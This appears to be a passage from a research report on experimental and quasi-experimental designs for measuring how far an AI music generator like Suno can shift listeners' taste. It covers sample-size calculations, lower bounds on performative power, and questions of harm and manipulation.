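The simplest experiment uses the hypothetical music specification above, in which the company can choose among five new default styles and the outcome is how people rate reference songs.

1. The company lists everyone who used the generator in the previous month. They all stay in the analysis, even if they later leave.
2. Participants rate the reference songs twice, a week apart. The gap between the two ratings shows how much people's answers vary by chance.
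3. The company randomly gives each person one of the new defaults or the old one for 12 weeks.
4. After six weeks, a random half of each group rates the songs again. The other half skips this session, so the researcher can later check whether rating the songs more often changes the answers.
5. The company restores the old default, and four weeks later everyone rates the songs a final time.

If the groups differ after six weeks but not at the end, the company can shift its audience's taste only while it keeps the new default in place.

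Ratings alone may miss some changes, because how much people like a song can differ from how it affects them emotionally. MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* describes an experiment in which the two diverged. Participants could also report how calm or energetic each reference song makes them feel.

Suno already has two versions that it could compare this way. According to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*, v6 is designed for polished results and v6-wild for less predictable ones. Paying subscribers can use both, so Suno could randomise which one it preselects for them without removing either option. Some people would switch back, so the test would measure the effect of the default rather than of using v6-wild all the time. Suno also has a Variety slider that rewrites people's style prompts, according to its *v6 FAQ*, so the test should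 start everyone on the same slider setting.

The company would also have to keep its hidden instructions unchanged for 12 weeks. *Who Controls the Conversation?* points out that several parties may be able to change a system prompt at any time without users seeing it. The paper shows that xAI repeatedly rewrote the instructions for its "Ask Grok" function within one week. An experiment on a system that changed this often would test a series of versions.

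### Randomising communities

When people share songs, the non-interference assumption fails. A researcher can reduce the problem by giving the same version to everyone in a community:

1. Map who sends songs to whom, and divide people into communities that share mostly among themselves.
2. Pair communities of similar size and taste, and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the new version.
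3. Have a random sample of each community rate the reference songs before, during and after the 12 weeks. Include people who never use the generator, since they may hear its songs from friends.
4. Average the ratings within each community and compare the averages.

It helps to give the new version to only half the people in some communities. One example is the earlier model of a promoted song, with a direct effect of 0.1 plays a week and an imitation strength of 0.5.

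| Share of the community that gets the promotion | Extra weekly plays among those who get it | Extra weekly plays among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 |
| Half | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| All | 0.20 | |

In the half-promoted community, the promoted and unpromoted halves differ by 0.10, and an experiment on individuals would find only this difference. The unpromoted half also differs by 0.05 from a community with no promotion, which is the effect that people pick up from one another.

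Some songs will still pass between communities, so this design also understates the full effect, though by less than an experiment on individuals.

### Suno's forced change to v6

When Warner settled its copyright lawsuit in November 2025, Suno agreed to launch licensed models and retire its existing ones, as Constantin reports. On 9 September 2026, Shulman (2026) announced three new models in *Introducing v6* and wrote that Suno would retire the old ones as v6 rolled out. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said this would happen the same day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Digimuziek's Dutch article *Suno v6* (2026), published five days later, reports that it did, and Suno has confirmed that no model before v6 remains available. People can still play their old songs, but they can only make new versions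 of them with v6.

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how this changed users' music or taste. The settlement would help with one, because Suno had committed itself to the change ten months earlier and so was probably not reacting to a shift in taste that September. An analysis could proceed as follows:

1. Collect songs that the same accounts made in the months before and after the change.
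2. Collect songs from a comparison group over the same months.
3. Check that the two groups followed similar trends beforehand.
4. Subtract the comparison group's change from the Suno users' change.
5. Repeat the calculation with false launch dates, which should give results close to zero.

Suppose that after Suno replaces its models, dance tracks rise from 30% to 40% of the songs its users make, while the share among users of its rival Udio rises from 28% to 31%. The estimated effect of the new models is ten points minus three, or seven points. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that the share among Suno users would also have risen by three points if Suno had kept its old models.

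*Data‑Driven Analysis of Text‑Conditioning in AI‑Generated Music* (2026) studies the prompts and lyrics that people gave to Suno and Udio. It appeared four months before v6, so its data might serve as a baseline.

The comparison group is the hardest part, because every Suno user lost the old models at once.

| Comparison group | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Udio users | How songs changed on a similar generator without v6 | Udio had its own upheaval a year earlier |
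| Suno users who had stayed on much older models | Whether a bigger change of model had a bigger effect | People who avoid new models may differ in other ways |
| Users of Suno Studio, its production software | How much of the change came from new download limits, which do not apply to Studio | They are more likely to be professionals |
| Free users | Whether v6-mini, the only new model they can use, had a different effect from v6 | They may use the service less seriously |
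| Musicians who do not use generators | How music changed in general | They may hear Suno's songs and respond to them |

After Udio settled with Universal, subscribers could no longer take their songs out of the app, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025). Some of them may have moved to Suno, and those who stayed may be people who never wanted to publish.

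Suno introduced download limits on 3 September, six days before releasing v6. Pro subscribers went from unlimited downloads to 20 songs a month and Premier subscribers to 60, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Suno exempts work done in Studio and sells extra downloads, according to its *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. A study of songs on streaming services would mix up the effects of the limits and the new models, since someone with 20 downloads may release only their favourites. Studying every song people generate would reduce this problem. The study should probably leave out the weeks just before 3 September, because people may have rushed to download songs before the limits began.

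Other things changed too. With v6, people can edit one line of a song in plain language, combine several songs, or start from a picture. The distributor Believe will consider releasing songs that its artists make on Suno. Three artists and the songwriter Jason Isbell filed a proposed class action against Suno on 1 September, and Canada's music rights society SOCAN sued the next day, so people were also reading bad news about the company. Digimuziek tells its readers they will have to learn to write prompts again, so the first few weeks of songs may show people struggling with a new tool, and a later measurement would be more useful.

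Which of these are confounders depends on the action set. If the action is everything Suno changed in September, the download limits and editing features are part of the company's effect, but the lawsuits are not. If the action is only a change in how the songs sound, the limits and features are confounders too, and the test has to separate out their effects.

An average across all users could also hide opposite changes. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) looks at the programming site Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release. People who had mostly asked questions began to ask fewer and answer more, while people who had mostly answered began to answer less. The total number of answers would have shown only the net change. For Suno, it would make sense to separate people who release songs from people who generate songs to listen to themselves.

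Such a study would measure what people make with Suno. Measuring taste would require ratings that people gave to reference works before 9 September, and nobody can collect those now. Researchers could prepare for the next retirement by asking a standing panel to rate the same works every month.

Image generators have many such dates. Adobe's *Generative AI model retirement* lists Ideogram 3.0 as retired from Adobe's products on 28 May 2026 and Google's Imagen 3 and 4 on 11 June. People who relied on other models in the same products would be a natural comparison group. Adobe's reasons for removing models include low usage and expired contracts. Removals due to expired contracts are better to study, because low usage may mean that people's taste had already changed. Suno made a smaller change in 2025, when it withdrew its v2 and v3 models from free users only, according to its *Model Availability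 Update (Sept 11, 2025)*. Paying users of v3 could be the comparison group, although few people may still have been using it by then.

### From ratings to a lower bound

The main weakness of the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance as a lower bound on $P$ is that chance differences between two samples inflate it.

If ratings follow a bell curve and a new default has no effect, the estimated distance still averages about $1.82/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, where $n$ is the number of people in each group. That is 0.058 for 1,000 people and 0.023 for 6,300. With 1,000 people per group, a careless investigator would report that a company with no power has a $P$ of at least 0.058.

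A permutation test checks whether the distance between groups is larger than chance would produce. The researcher shuffles the group labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones. The test can provide evidence of an effect, but it does not give a lower bound on the effect's size.

The researcher can get a lower bound on $P$ from a standard result called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. If a score changes by at most one point when a rating changes by one point, the difference between the two groups' average scores can't exceed the earth mover's distance, so it can't exceed $P$ either. Two such scores are the rating itself and its distance from 7. If everyone rates ballads 7 under the old default, and the new one raises half of the ratings to 8 and lowers the rest to 6, the average rating stays the same. The average distance from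 7 rises from 0 to 1, which matches the one-point change in each person's rating.

The researcher should choose the score using half of the participants and calculate the bound from the other half, to avoid picking whichever score happens to look largest. The researcher can use the same split to choose which of the five defaults to report. Participants should also rate several songs on different days, because a score like distance from 7 rises even if the new default only makes their answers more erratic.

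The earth mover's distance doesn't change when listeners trade places, but ratings from before the experiment make these shifts measurable, because we can compare each listener's change instead of their final value. If two listeners swap values of 0.2 and 0.8, their changes are +0.6 and −0.6, while the changes in a stable comparison group are all zero. The earth mover's distance between the two groups' changes is 0.6. This is still a valid lower bound, because each person's starting value is the same with or without the new default.

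### How many people would it take?

The experiment on X's feed algorithm shifted political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. Musical taste might move less, so a researcher could plan to detect a shift of 0.05. If ratings have a standard deviation of two points out of ten, that is a tenth of a point. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 6{,}300,$$

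where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding a real effect of this size. Testing all five new defaults against the old one takes about 38,000 people, before allowing for dropouts or for splitting the sample.

If people's ratings before and after the experiment correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first rating cuts the required sample size by about half, to 3,200 people per group.

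Detecting an effect takes far fewer people than putting a useful lower bound on it. With 6,300 people per group and an estimated effect of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.085. Raising the expected lower bound to 0.04 would take about 77,000 people per group.

Randomising communities costs more, because people in the same community tend to have similar taste and each additional one provides less new information. The required number grows by a factor of

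$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of people measured in each community and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between communities. With $m = 100$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the factor is 1.99, so each side of the experiment needs about 12,500 people in 125 communities.

Measuring more people in each community soon makes little difference. With 1,000 people in each, the researcher still needs 69 communities per side, and adding more people can't reduce that below 63. Few researchers could recruit so many separate communities, so most would probably have to test for a larger effect.

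### Systems that learn during the test

A generator that keeps learning can change what an experiment measures. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes how this happened in a campaign that was meant to reduce night-time use of a video platform but increased it. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted short videos in which celebrities encouraged people to go to sleep. Many viewers responded well to the celebrities, and the evidence suggests that the recommender learned this and kept showing them related videos after the campaign.

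Suno could have a similar problem. It makes two songs for each request and, according to Music Business Worldwide, uses people's preferences between them to learn what they are likely to enjoy. If the same model learns from people with a new default and people with the old one, the first group's responses will affect what the second group hears. If the new default would raise ratings of dance tracks by 0.10 points, but shared learning raises them by 0.04 in the comparison group, the experiment would find an effect of only 0.06.

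The company could prevent this by not updating the model until the test is over. The test would then measure the effect of a fixed generator, which leaves out part of the power of a company that normally retrains every month. The company could instead train a separate model for each group on that group's own responses. But two models can differ by chance, so it would need to train several for each default to isolate the default's effect. Even then, a model trained on a small experiment would have less data to learn from than one used by the whole audience.

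### Who can run these tests?

Suno and its competitors could already run randomised experiments on their users, but they have little reason to publish a result that makes them look powerful. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti et al., 2026) describes the same problem in social media, where platforms constantly run large experiments but rarely disclose them, and have worked with outside academics in only a few selected cases.

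Outsiders can imitate some changes to a generator without the company's help. Powermeter imitated changes to search results with a browser extension, and a similar extension could add "slow piano" whenever a volunteer's request for a song leaves the style open. The extension could not imitate a new model. Researchers could also build their own app on a model they control, although volunteers might use it differently from a generator they chose themselves.

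Researchers can run experiments on open social networks such as Bluesky, which let outsiders build the feeds that people see. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe how. A feed that randomly showed some people glossy AI pictures and others grainy ones would test how exposure affects viewers, without involving the company that made the generator. Researchers can study a forced change without any control over the system, as long as they have data from before the change.

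Company records may sometimes be enough to measure a generator's power without an experiment. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) shows how to estimate from such data how far a platform can steer consumption, under two main conditions. Something outside the platform has to shift what people consume, and the platform's algorithm has to respond suitably. A film that revives an old ballad might cause such a shift for a music generator that adapts to each listener. The method would help little with a default that stays the same whatever people play.

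### Comparing the result with a human artist

A lower bound of 0.05 standard deviations is hard to interpret on its own, because human musicians change people's taste too. The researcher could add another group that listens to one influential artist for the same number of hours. If the generator's new default changes ratings of the reference songs by 0.05 and the artist changes them by 0.15, the artist has three times the effect per hour of listening.

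The comparison also depends on reach. If the generator reaches 60% of listeners and the artist 30%, the averages over all listeners are 0.030 and 0.045, and the artist's lead shrinks to 1.5 times the generator's figure. A fair comparison would also use a very influential artist, since $P$ describes the most effective action a company could take, not a typical one.

Hit songs are harder to use as a baseline, because songs often become hits when taste is already shifting toward them. Separate worlds like those in Music Lab would help, because chance can make different songs popular in each. If people in every world also rated the same set of other songs, differences between the worlds would show how much a hit changes taste. The playlist studies already provide a rough baseline for consumption, since they found that a place on Today's Top Hits brought a song about one extra play per follower.

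An artist and a company with the same measured effect may still differ in what they could do next. The company can change its default every week and personalise it, while the artist might need two years to make another album and can't give each listener a different one. Artists also move audiences in many different directions, which an average distance doesn't show. If ten artists each move a different tenth of the audience by 0.5, each towards a different genre, the average distance is 0.5, the same as if one generator moved the whole audience by 0.5 towards piano music. Researchers should therefore report the direction of the changes alongside their size.

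### When is power harmful?

Hardt and colleagues set three conditions for treating performative power as a measure of harm. The data point has to record the sensitive features that the company affects, the distance has to match how much a change matters to people, and the action set has to reflect what the company actually does.

For a music generator that keeps people awake, the data point could be hours of sleep. The difference in hours would be a poor measure of distance, because going from five hours to four is probably worse than going from nine to eight. If the action set included playing music at full volume all night, the test would give an alarming figure that had nothing to do with the company's conduct.

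Even then, $P$ would count sleep gained as well as sleep lost. In Hardt and colleagues' model of strategic classification, a person loses something with every move away from their original position, so the distance moved can stand for a loss. Most changes in taste don't involve such a loss. A study of harm therefore needs to report gains and losses separately.

A generator with low measured performative power can still be unsafe, because the average effect can be small even when a few people change a lot. It may also harm people outside the measured population, such as session musicians who lose work while listeners are content.

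### Manipulation or a welcome change?

People often want their taste to change. Someone whose friends love jazz may start listening to it in the hope of learning to enjoy it. If a generator helps them, the change adds to the company's $P$, but few would call it manipulation.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* defines "safe shifts" in people's preferences. One option is to treat the changes that would have happened without the recommender as safe, and to penalise it for moving preferences far from that path. Otherwise, it may make preferences easier to satisfy instead of serving the ones people have. A comparison group in an experiment gives a rough idea of the path preferences would have taken. But a change can depart from that path and still be welcome, like a newfound love of jazz.

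*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* starts from people's preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing to enjoy jazz or to depend less on background music. A change that fits a person's meta-preferences respects their autonomy, even if a recommender caused it.

An experiment could measure this fairly cheaply. Before it starts, participants would say which kinds of music they want to like more and which they want to like less. Afterwards, the researcher would tell them how their ratings had changed and ask whether they were glad of the change. The earlier answers matter more, because the generator could also have changed which music participants want to like. Someone who now loves slow piano music may be glad of the change because they now love it.

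Suppose two companies are each found to have a performative power of at least half a rating point. At the first, 80% of the shift is towards music that people had said they wanted to enjoy. At the second, only 10% is, and the rest is towards the style that costs the company least to generate. The second company has more to explain, although its measured power is the same.
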